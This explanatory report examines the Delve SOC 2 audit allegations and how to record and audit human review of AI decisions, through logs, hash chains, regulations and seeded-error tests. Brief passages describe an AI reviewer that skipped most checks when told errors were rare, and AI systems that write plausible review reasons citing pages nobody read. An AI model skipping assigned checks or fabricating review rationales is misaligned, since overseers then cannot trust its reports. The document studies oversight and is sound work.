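Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve. Its valuation reached $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. The following March a former customer, writing as DeepDelver and helped by people at other customers, published an analysis of those drafts. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that Delve wrote the auditors'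 conclusions itself and that the audit firms merely signed them.

An analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports found the same sentence about security software on staff computers in 493 of them. The most widely repeated claim, that 493 of the 494 reports were almost the same, overstates this result. The sentence comes from the section where the company describes itself, and a platform might legitimately offer standard wording there. The count shows that nearly all the drafts came from a common template, but not how much of the remaining text matched.

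The evidence about the auditor's part of the reports is more serious. Some drafts had no signature, company description or network diagram because the customer had not supplied them, but according to DeepDelver, they already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion. In one, somebody had typed "sdf" into several fields, apparently to test the software, and it had still generated a report. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also reports an allegation that conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. If a Type II report covers January to March, nobody can know in February that a control worked throughout.

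Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type II reports. All 259 stated, in a sentence missing the same word, that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because there had been none. The lack of incidents is less damning than it sounds, because if each company had a 1% chance of an incident during the period, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one.

The same 259 drafts also stated that no customer had left any of the companies. If each company had just a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 700 billion. Companies lose customers all the time, so the statement was almost certainly false for many of them. An auditor who had asked each company for a list of former customers would have had to change the statement.

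These were drafts, however, and an auditor might have corrected them, so whether the allegation of fraud holds depends largely on what happened before the final report. DeepDelver compared the two versions for a company called Ziina and found only one difference, the audit firm's digital signature. The post claims the same for the other companies but shows few comparisons. An auditor who had tested everything and agreed with the draft could also have left the text unchanged, but that explanation is much less plausible when the text includes a statement as unlikely as the one about departing customers.

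Most of the leaked drafts were for an audit firm called Accorp. Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve.

### Templates and evidence

The other main allegation concerns evidence that customers gave to the auditors. DeepDelver describes a platform that offered ready-made board minutes, a ready-made risk assessment and three invented security incidents for a practice exercise. A customer could accept each with a click. The company's public "trust page", which tells prospective customers about its security, listed measures such as data recovery exercises before the company had done any work.

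Delve denies faking evidence or issuing audit reports. It says the minutes and forms were templates, "starting points only", which customers were responsible for reviewing, changing and completing. It also says that other platforms offer similar templates, and that reports overlap because companies adopt the same standard controls.

A template does differ from false evidence. A form for board minutes with spaces for the date, attendees and decisions is a template, but it becomes false evidence when somebody submits it for a meeting that never took place. According to Delve, the customer is the one who does that. DeepDelver partly concedes this, admitting that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

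But a platform's design affects how often customers do this. If the minutes are already filled in and the button is labelled "accept", a busy founder may never ask whether the meeting happened, much as a hurried reviewer accepts an AI system's output. An auditor should catch false minutes by asking a director what the board discussed or by looking for the calendar invitation.

The distinction also doesn't address one of the accusations, though Delve's general denial covers it. DeepDelver says that several employees at the author's company never did their security training or background checks, and that Delve marked these tasks as complete and attached identical evidence for each person. If this is true, the false evidence didn't come from a customer misusing a template.

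Delve sold its service as AI, but DeepDelver complains that it had very little automation. According to DeepDelver, many of the "integrations" with other software were folders for screenshots that staff had to take by hand. Kaushik replies in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the post ignored more than 600 automated tests. Both could be right, since a platform can check hundreds of cloud settings automatically and still rely on a form for everything that people do. A log of settings would be fairly good evidence, but the disputed documents were mostly about events that no software had recorded, such as meetings and training.

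### Delve's later changes and the lawsuit

In April 2026 Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and security tests, and stopped all automation involved in the auditors' work. It also promised to label templates more clearly and to let customers and auditors communicate directly. These changes address the weaknesses that the post described, but a company might make them to calm its customers even if the accusations were false.

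Kaushik also said the leak was a "targeted cyberattack" by somebody who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. In a December email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, he had blamed human error for exposing the spreadsheet. How the author got the drafts may matter in court, but it has little bearing on what they contain. Delve in effect confirmed that the spreadsheet was genuine by describing it as stolen company data.

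Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The removal does not establish that Delve committed fraud.

The allegations are before a Texas court in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies AI developers with training data. ComplianceHub (2026), a trade website, reports that attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program, and released two malicious versions. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. An amended complaint of 5 April 2026 accuses Delve of fabricating at least 494 reports and names Mercor and LiteLLM's maker as co-defendants.

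The figure of 494 matches the number of SOC 2 drafts in the leak, so the complaint probably relies on the same evidence as the post and does not independently confirm it. The plaintiffs may also struggle to connect Delve to their loss. TechCrunch confirmed that Mercor was not a Delve customer. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, and even a thorough audit might not have prevented the credential theft. When ComplianceHub described the case, no court had found any of the defendants liable.

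### How the accounting profession responded

Accountants had described the problem before anyone publicly accused Delve. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy warned that dozens of software vendors were promising SOC 2 "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not CPA firms and cannot issue reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small, to issue them. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some providers' work, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same."

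Such a network puts the auditor's independence at risk. An auditor who gets most of her clients from one platform has a reason to please it. If the platform promises customers a clean report in two weeks, she may lose the next referral if she finds a serious problem in the second week. The Journal of Accountancy notes that agreeing to unrealistic deadlines, or working with a platform that promises favourable results, can call an accountant's independence into question. Even a customer who chooses and pays the auditor may not know how much that auditor depends on the platform.

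The number of reports a firm signs can show that it isn't doing proper examinations. Suppose a firm signs 1,000 SOC 2 reports a year, and a proper examination takes 60 hours. The firm needs 60,000 hours of work, or about 33 full-time staff. If it has only four, they can spend about seven hours on each report.

The accountants who gave this warning compete with the cheaper firms, and the vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible, which may well be true. A low price is a reason to ask which tests the auditor performed, though it does not prove that the audit was bad.

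The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has turned to peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a sample of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA warned these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can seem sound by itself. Where the risk is high, reviewers may choose several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody adapted them to the client, the work is "nonconforming", meaning that it materially fails professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay for outside reviews of finished work.

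The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these peer reviews early in the process from 1 June, and to have specialists recheck some of their conclusions. Revisions to the attestation standards for examinations, the category that includes SOC 2, are at the proposal stage. Peer review can force a careless firm to improve, but it happens after customers have relied on the reports. It also checks only the accountants, not the platforms, which can still advertise audits completed in days.

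### Two different failures

Horizon recorded real transactions, along with some that never happened. Evidence of its faults existed all along in Fujitsu's error log and incident records. The accused subpostmasters could not get this evidence, and the courts did not require the Post Office to prove first that Horizon was reliable. Earlier disclosure could have saved many of them from conviction.

Such disclosure might achieve little in the Delve case. If the allegations are true, nobody tested the controls, so there would be no test records to obtain. A customer reading the final report would see a list of tests, a clean result and an accountant's signature, and would have no reason to question it, whereas Castleton knew that something was wrong with his accounts. The safeguard that would have helped Delve's customers is an auditor who chooses what to examine and is free to report a failure.

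A record of human review can fail in both ways. Suppose the insurer's log shows that Dr Menon spent six seconds on Ruth Adler's file, but he had already spent twenty minutes with the documents, and the timer started only when he returned to the approval screen. Like the Post Office branch managers, he could be accused because of a figure that only his employer could check. The software also adds a ready-made paragraph to some approvals, which may make it look as if someone reviewed the file when no one did.

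## What a credible record of review contains

A credible record of review lets a stranger reconstruct what information Dr Menon had, what he did with it and why he made his decision. Menon should also recognise the record as a fair account.

### A record for Ruth Adler's scan

Suppose the insurer has redesigned its screen. The reviewer now opens the file first, types a provisional view, and only then sees the software's recommendation. Adler's request arrives, and Menon still gets it wrong. The record might look like this:

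| Field | Entry (invented) | Doubt it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 40 pages, received by fax; software could not read pages 29–34; fingerprint of the file | Does the auditor have the same documents? |
| Versions | Model 4.2; screen layout 7; coverage policy of 1 March | Which software and which rule led to this result? |
| Output | Refuse, "no conservative treatment documented"; confidence 99% | What did the system recommend? |
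| Shown to the reviewer | File, output and policy clause; no warning about unreadable pages | Could he have known about the problem? |
| Opened by the reviewer | Pages 1–28 | Did he look at the evidence? |
| Judgement beforehand | "Probably refuse, no physio so far" (10:40) | Did he form a view of his own? |
| Decision | Approved the refusal; could have covered the scan or asked for documents | Did he have a real choice? |
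| Reason | "No physio in the notes. Page 29 on looks like repeat faxes." Typed by Menon | Is the reason about this patient, and who wrote it? |
| Identity and authority | Dr Menon, licensed physician; password and phone code; may override without a manager's consent | Was it him, and could he say no? |
| Times | File opened 10:20; recommendation shown 10:41:54; signed 10:42:00; letter sent 17:00 | Did the review come before the letter, and what do the six seconds measure? |
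| Later outcome | Insurer reversed the refusal on appeal: physiotherapy letter on page 31 | Was the decision right? |

This record gives evidence both for and against Menon that a user name and a time would not. He spent twenty minutes on the file and reached his own view before he saw the recommendation, but he never opened page 31, and his stated reason explains why. The record also shows that the insurer was partly at fault, because the software had detected six unreadable pages and the screen did not mention them. Without the field for what he was shown, Menon would seem entirely at fault.

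The software has to save some of these fields at the time, because nobody can recreate them later. A generative model may answer the same question differently the next day, so the insurer must store the output itself. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World*, a literature review by Bailo, Nittari and colleagues (2026), reports that different techniques for explaining a model can give conflicting explanations of the same case, which complicates audit trails. An explanation that the insurer generates later for the auditor may therefore differ from the one Menon read. The paper also recommends logging changes to both the model and the interface. In Adler's case, a change to the screen layout could have removed the warning.

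The field for opened pages is the easiest to misread. A doctor can scroll through forty pages in ten seconds without reading them, or print the file and read it at a desk, which the log won't show. A specific reason is better evidence because, unlike "I have reviewed the full clinical record", it can be checked. An auditor can open the file and see whether pages 1–28 mention physiotherapy.

For software agents, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effect. Each stage has a minimum set of fields, and each handoff between agents gets its own entry. If an engineer approves the deletion of 4,000 customer records, the log should contain the exact command, the database it targeted, the description the engineer saw, and the number of records actually deleted. With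 only the description, an auditor could not tell whether the agent did what the engineer approved.

### What medicine makers must record

Drug manufacturers already work under detailed rules on electronic records. These rules do not bind a health insurer, but they address many of the same doubts.

In the United States, the rules are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. To deter falsification, companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures.

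eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* adds that a signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". A bare "approve" button leaves this open. Menon's click could mean that he read the file, that he checked the summary against the policy, or only that he accepts responsibility. An insurer that adopted the rule would have to choose a meaning and display it beside the button.

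Part 11 is in force, but according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing certain provisions on validation, audit trails, and keeping and copying records. Companies must still keep the records that other FDA rules require.

The European Union's counterpart is Annex 11 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The version in force, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), is fairly mild. Manufacturers should assess the risks and then consider whether to build an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions into their systems. They should document the reason for each change and review the trail regularly.

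A draft revision of *Annex 11*, which EU inspectors wrote with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, is much stricter. It would require the audit trail to record each change as it happens, including who made it, when, and the old and new values. No user could edit the trail. Shared accounts that can change data would count as a violation of data integrity, and people would have to prove their identity again each time they sign. If anyone altered a signed record, it would have to appear as unsigned.

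The draft also recommends that the people who read the trail not be directly involved in the work under review, and that they concentrate on risky changes, because reading every entry "may not be effective".

The draft has an important gap for human review of AI. It requires software to ask for a reason when somebody changes a value. Under such a rule, Menon would have to give a reason for an override but could approve a refusal without giving one, and an inattentive reviewer mostly approves. The draft's rule for alarms would be a better model for approving an AI system's output. Anyone who acknowledges a critical alarm should add a comment explaining why, even if they change no data.

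### Human review in the draft Annex 22

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft of a new annex on AI, deals with the reviewer directly. It applies to models with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. When such a model advises a human operator, and the manufacturer has tested it less because a person will decide, the manufacturer must:

- describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use;
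- monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process"; and
- keep records of the review, which may have to cover every output.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade. The manufacturer may test the model less, but the reviewer becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. Bhandari thinks monitoring the reviewer is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer has to measure how well its staff do the job today. Few organisations in this field seem to have done that.

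One of Bhandari's clients used an AI tool to classify the risk of departures from normal procedure in its factories. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the client compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated everything from one site as medium or low risk, although some of the incidents deserved a high rating. The developers had trained the model on a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and the model gave low scores when it did not find words such as "sterile".

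The client could detect this fault because each entry recorded the site, which let it group the approvals. Reading the entries one at a time would not have revealed the fault, even if every entry had been perfect. In Adler's record, the note that her file came by fax serves the same purpose. If faxed requests were refused much more often than typed ones, the insurer would have a reason to investigate before anybody appealed.

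Neither draft is final. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary notes of the HMA-EMA group focused on AI with industry stakeholders* (2026) reports about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. Under the agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors aim to give the European Commission final texts of both annexes by the end of 2026. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November.

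Its scope may also change. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical manufacturing uses, and for other uses it makes qualified staff responsible for checking the output. Many respondents to the consultation seem to have wanted a looser rule. In *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for a workshop in June and July 2026, the European Medicines Agency asked experts what human-in-the-loop oversight would still be necessary if manufacturers added technical safeguards. It also asked whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

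### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems in many fields to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Like the Act's rule on human oversight, this duty will not apply before December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

The Act requires traceability but mostly doesn't specify what the log must contain. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, and these include the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, a company could log every model output in detail and still have no record of what the reviewer saw.

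Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19, unless another law sets a different period. Flux Point Studios, a software company, quotes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it. Adler's auditor drew her case eight months after the refusal. An insurer that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have had the logs of that decision.

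### How a hash chain exposes changes

An insurer facing a lawsuit might want to change a recorded review time from six seconds to six minutes, and an administrator with full access to the database could do so in a moment. Append-only storage makes this harder. It accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date, so corrections are added as new entries and the original stays visible. Anyone who can turn off this protection could still alter the record. The draft Annex 11 reserves that power for an administrator who takes no part in the work itself, and requires the system to log any use of it.

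A hash chain reveals a change even if somebody gets past this protection. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives a different one. In a chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new record and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*).

A toy version shows the effect. Let each record be a review time in seconds. To get the next fingerprint, multiply the last one by 7, add the new time, and keep the final two digits. The chain starts from 1. Somebody later changes the first review from 6 seconds to 360:

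| Record | Original time | Original fingerprint | Time after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 360 | 67 |
| 2 | 240 | 31 | 240 | 09 |
| 3 | 95 | 12 | 95 | 58 |

Only the first time changed, but every fingerprint after it is different. An organisation can use this as follows:

1. When a reviewer signs, the software computes the fingerprint and stores it with the record.
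2. Every evening, the software sends the latest fingerprint and the number of records to somebody outside the organisation, such as the auditor.
3. Months later, the auditor recalculates the chain from the stored records.
4. If the result matches the fingerprint from that evening, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since.

The toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing 6 to 106 leaves every fingerprint unchanged. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints (a 78-digit number), and there is no known practical way to find two records that share one.

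The insurer needs to send the fingerprint outside because an administrator who altered the first record could recalculate all the later fingerprints and make the insurer's own copy look consistent. Even with an outside copy, a change made before the evening's fingerprint is sent would go unnoticed. The chain also cannot restore the original record, so the insurer still needs a backup.

An organisation may later have to delete medical files, so the insurer can put only the file's fingerprint in the permanent log and keep the forty pages elsewhere. After it deletes the pages, the chain still works, but nobody can see what Menon read.

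A matching chain shows that nobody has altered the record, but the record may have been false when the software made it. If the software adds a sentence stating that the physician reviewed the full clinical record, the chain will preserve that sentence whether or not anyone opened the file. A chain would also have preserved the three false £8,000 deliveries that Horizon recorded at Dalmellington. A chain also doesn't reveal that an entry was never made. On 17 June the insurer's 400 unsigned letters produced no approvals, so they would have left no visible break in a chain of approvals, though they would have appeared in a chain of letters.

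### How staff see the record

A record that shows Menon did not rush also shows his employer how long he spends on each file. Whether he trusts the record depends on who reads it and how they use it.

There is still little research on reviewers' own experience. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had all graded student work. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. All four groups started by regrading every answer themselves. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

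Three of the groups wanted a clearer account of what they were responsible for. One participant felt bad about taking away points that the AI had awarded, because the student would otherwise have kept them. Another felt safer sharing the responsibility with the AI. Participants also wanted to see the effect of their corrections, know where the AI was least certain, and discuss odd cases with other reviewers. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for strange answers.

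Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, partly because it would have led them back to grading every answer. Adler's record, however, needs an entry for every case. The insurer can't avoid such entries where the law requires a clinician to decide each refusal. But if a person is meant to watch over a system and look for patterns, requiring a click on each case may produce thousands of records with very little oversight.

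The workshops did not set out to study fear of blame or surveillance, and twelve people in an exercise with no jobs at stake provide little evidence about it. The disputes described earlier give staff some grounds for concern. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards on speed, and the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using figures they could not check. These cases show what an employer can do with a record, but not how often reviewers hold back because of it.

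Reviewers are likely to be less candid if their overrides can be held against them. Suppose Menon has doubts about 50 of every 1,000 refusals, and overrides or queries all of them. The insurer then starts to count against him each override that a manager disagrees with. He now acts only on the 10 cases where he is surest. His override rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the software appears to have improved in the monthly report, although it makes the same mistakes as before. The insurer has lost 40 warnings, and may respond to the apparent improvement by reviewing fewer cases.

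Scoring also affects what people write. Menon's remark about repeat faxes was wrong, but it shows how he missed the letter. If a manager might quote such a remark in his appraisal, he has a reason to choose a safe sentence from a menu or let an AI system write one. Repeated template text is easy to spot, but an AI system can write a different, plausible reason for every case, citing dates and page numbers the reviewer never looked at. The record should label each reason as typed, chosen from a list or drafted by software, and keep the draft beside any edits. Someone could still retype a generated sentence, but otherwise an auditor can see how much of the text the reviewer wrote.

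Some frontline staff would like more access to such records. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy memo on Medicaid, says that patients, clinicians and regulators often can't see whether meaningful human oversight took place. It argues that automated systems routinely override nurses' judgement, and proposes that nurses lead audits of AI systems. Such audits, so far only a proposal, would let staff read the records that describe their work.

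### Practices that might earn trust

Four practices are common suggestions, and none has strong evidence behind it in human review of AI:

| Practice | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason when the reviewer agrees as well as when they override | Indirect and mixed. Designs that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance, but doctors who judged first did no better in a medical trial | Pasted or AI-written reasons |
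| Let staff add corrections to the record | One telling case. Horizon gave branch managers no way to dispute a figure | Self-serving corrections |
| Keep learning separate from discipline | Borrowed from aviation, which has long used confidential reports of mistakes | The promise may not hold in court |
| Tell reviewers what happened to their cases | Mixed. Workshop participants wanted feedback, but doctors in a simulation struggled to learn from results that an AI system's labels were wrong | Feedback from an unrepresentative set of cases |

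An insurer can save reviewers time by requiring written reasons for only a sample of their decisions. If Menon approves 50 refusals a day and each reason takes 30 seconds to type, he spends 25 minutes typing reasons. If the software picks one approval in ten at random for him to explain, he spends two and a half minutes. He should not know in advance which cases it will pick, or he may take care only with those.

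Allowing corrections takes little effort and is probably worthwhile even without a trial. If Menon read a file on paper, he could add a note to explain the short time on screen. The original entry would stay, as Part 11 requires of drug companies, so an auditor could weigh the note against it and notice if he always added such notes after a complaint.

Separating learning from discipline is harder, because somebody has to answer for a false record. One workable rule is to discipline reviewers for lies but not for mistakes. Menon mistakenly believed that the last pages were repeat faxes, and a quality team with no say over his pay could use that mistake to improve the screen. If he had signed a false statement that he read all forty pages, his manager would have a legitimate reason to discipline him. The insurer should not promise him secrecy, though, because a court could demand the quality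 team's notes, as one did with UnitedHealth's performance records.

Few refusals lead to an appeal, and nobody appeals when an insurer pays for an unnecessary scan. If Menon's only feedback came from successful appeals, he might learn to approve everything. So the insurer should also tell him about cases that a colleague has re-read, including approvals and refusals that were right. The feedback should be specific enough for him to know what to do differently with the next file, such as a note that the letter was on page 31, among pages he had taken for repeat faxes, rather than a monthly accuracy score of 97%.

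## How auditors test whether review took place

Even a complete record of Ruth Adler's case covers only one review. To judge whether the insurer's doctors generally examine refusals properly, an auditor can ask them, inspect what they signed, watch them work, have another expert redo their cases, or plant errors and count how many they catch.

### From asking staff to redoing their cases

Asking the reviewer is the weakest way to test whether review took place. Dr Menon may sincerely say that he reads every file and still be wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' financial controls, does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence, and neither does AS 1105. His answers can still help the auditor plan other tests. If he says he opens a file only when the summary looks odd, the auditor should check cases where the summary looked fine.

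The standard ranks observation next, then inspection of documents, and finally re-performance, in which the auditor does the work again. Inspection deserves to rank above observation when a document has content, such as a reviewer's notes and calculations. A bare signature has so little content that watching a doctor for an hour probably provides better evidence. But Menon is likely to take more care while somebody watches him, and the auditor sees only one morning's work.

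To re-perform a review, an independent doctor gets the original forty pages and the coverage policy, but not the software's recommendation or Menon's decision, because either could influence the new judgement. Experts sometimes disagree, so another doctor should settle disputed cases, also without seeing Menon's decision. The sample should include cases where Menon agreed with the software, because an auditor who checked only overrides would miss Adler's case.

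*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI companies, proposing that they examine random samples of past AI-generated work and record what review each item had, what defects it contained, and how long those defects went unnoticed.

Having an expert redo cases shows whether the decisions were right, but it is a poor test of whether anyone reviewed them. Suppose 2% of the software's refusals are wrong and a doctor signs them all unread. The expert will still agree with that doctor 98% of the time. If a second doctor catches 70% of the errors and never changes a correct refusal, the expert will agree with that doctor 99.4% of the time. In 300 redone cases, that is about six wrong decisions against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deliberately planting errors among the cases gives the auditor many more wrong outputs to count.

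### How auditors judge a manager's review

Auditors of company accounts have a similar problem when a manager reads a monthly report and signs it. According to PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. PCAOB inspectors had found that the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls in 46 of the 309 audits they examined. Weak testing of managers' reviews was a common fault.

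The auditor has to find out what the manager examined, what the manager expected to see, and how large a difference would have prompted a question. In the alert's example, a company has four branches, and each branch's financial controller compares expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats the comparison with the same information for selected months and checks whether the controller investigated the differences above the threshold. The auditor also considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch errors that matter.

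A conscientious reviewer can miss a fault if the threshold for asking questions is badly chosen. Suppose the insurer's medical director compares each month's refusal rate with last year's and asks questions only if they differ by more than two percentage points. The insurer normally refuses 8,800 of 44,000 requests, or 20%. One month, a new fault in reading faxes causes 500 extra refusals. The rate rises to 21.1%, so she signs the report without asking anything. If the report had listed the 2,200 faxed requests separately, she would have seen their refusal rate jump from 20% to about 43%.

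The alert also warns auditors not to conclude that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts. If the insurer's software happened to make no mistakes in June, the month's results would not show whether Menon could have caught one.

### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many refusal letters went out before a doctor signed them. If a share *p* of the letters failed in this way, the chance that *n* randomly chosen letters are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

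*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule of three is a shortcut for this formula. If one of the 59 letters lacked a signature, the auditor could say only that the rate is probably below 8%. To say it is probably below 5% with one failure, the auditor would have needed a sample of 93 letters. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good may well get a good result by chance.

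Ruling out a 5% failure rate may also be less reassuring than it seems, because 5% of 8,800 letters is 440, more than the 400 that went out unsigned on 17 June.

Random samples are especially likely to miss rare, severe failures. Suppose 20 of the month's 8,800 refusals concerned suspected cancer, and doctors mishandled ten of them. A random sample of 299 has about a 50% chance of including none of the 20, and about a 71% chance of missing all ten mishandled cases. The auditor should read all 20. Other good targets are files with unreadable pages, approvals given within seconds, and decisions made on days when the insurer was clearing a backlog.

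The auditor has to report these results separately from the random sample, because finding that 10 of 20 cancer cases were wrong does not mean half of all refusals were. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them.

### Planting known errors

Suppose the insurer places 60 seeded errors of three types in the doctors' queue, and the doctors catch 42:

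| Seeded error (invented results) | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| The summary describes another patient | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| The software misapplied the coverage policy | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| The summary omits a letter that is in the file | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| All | 42 of 60 | 70% |

The doctors' true catch rate on errors like these could be somewhat higher or lower than 70%. One standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, is

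[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the observed rate (0.7), *n* is the number of errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 58% to 80%. To narrow the range to about five points either side, the insurer would need around 320 seeded errors.

The overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors the insurer plants, so an insurer that wanted a flattering result could plant mostly patient mix-ups. If most of the software's real mistakes are omissions, as in Adler's case, the doctors' catch rate in their daily work is probably closer to 35% than to 70%.

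*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how hard it is to choose good errors. Researchers planted 100 errors in scientific papers, ten in each, to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models quickly caught them, so the test was useless for comparing models. To create better errors, the researchers had to delete material, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The insurer could similarly remove a letter from the software's summary but leave it in the file.

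The test also needs correct recommendations, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error. If the doctors also received 300 requests with correct recommendations and wrongly changed nine, their false override rate would be 3%, with a range of about 1.6% to 5.6%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI systems, used an unaltered copy of each paper to count false alarms. It also spread 12 errors over three further copies, because a paper containing all 12 would have been unrealistic.

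The insurer has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's judgements of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. Noticing an error does not help a patient unless the reviewer changes the decision or asks for more information.

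Auditors need a different test for people who watch an AI agent and can stop it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends drills that measure how long these people take to stop the system and whether they stop it before it could cause harm. A company could run such a drill on a copy of its database.

### Running the test fairly

The insurer should never change a real patient's pending request to create a test. It can build test cases from old files, with invented identities, and set the mail software to block any letter about them. Then no one is affected if a doctor approves a wrong refusal. Somebody outside the claims department should keep the list of test cases, so that the insurer can remove them from its statistics and nobody can warn the doctors.

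Testing can still harm patients by taking up doctors' time. At five minutes each, the 360 test cases would take 30 hours, and real patients would wait longer unless the insurer reduced the doctors' other work.

The insurer should tell the doctors beforehand that it uses seeded cases, why it uses them, and who will see the results, but not which cases are seeded. Soon after the review, it should tell each doctor which errors they missed. It should also report results for the group, to avoid punishing honest mistakes and because individual scores are imprecise. A doctor who caught five of ten errors could have a true catch rate of anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

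The number of seeded errors may affect how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, so its results may not apply to people. When the researchers told the reviewer that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three-quarters of cases, and it checked more as the error rate rose. A test with many errors could therefore measure doctors when they are more alert than usual. If the insurer seeded one case in 50, it would need 3,000 cases to plant 60 errors. Ten doctors who each read 50 files a day would finish them in six working days.

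### Reading times, override rates and other signals

Auditors often start with indirect signals because they are cheap to collect. Each has more than one explanation:

| Signal | One explanation | Another explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short review times | Nobody read the files | Doctors read them on paper | Check whether longer files take longer, and ask how the doctors work |
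| Few overrides | Doctors accept everything | The system is usually right | Redo a random sample |
| One doctor overrides much more than the others | The others are careless | That doctor gets harder cases | Assign cases at random |
| Identical reasons | Doctors paste them | The same policy clause applies | Compare the reasons with the files |
| Few successful appeals | The decisions are sound | People don't know how to appeal, or fear the consequences | Redo refusals that nobody appealed |

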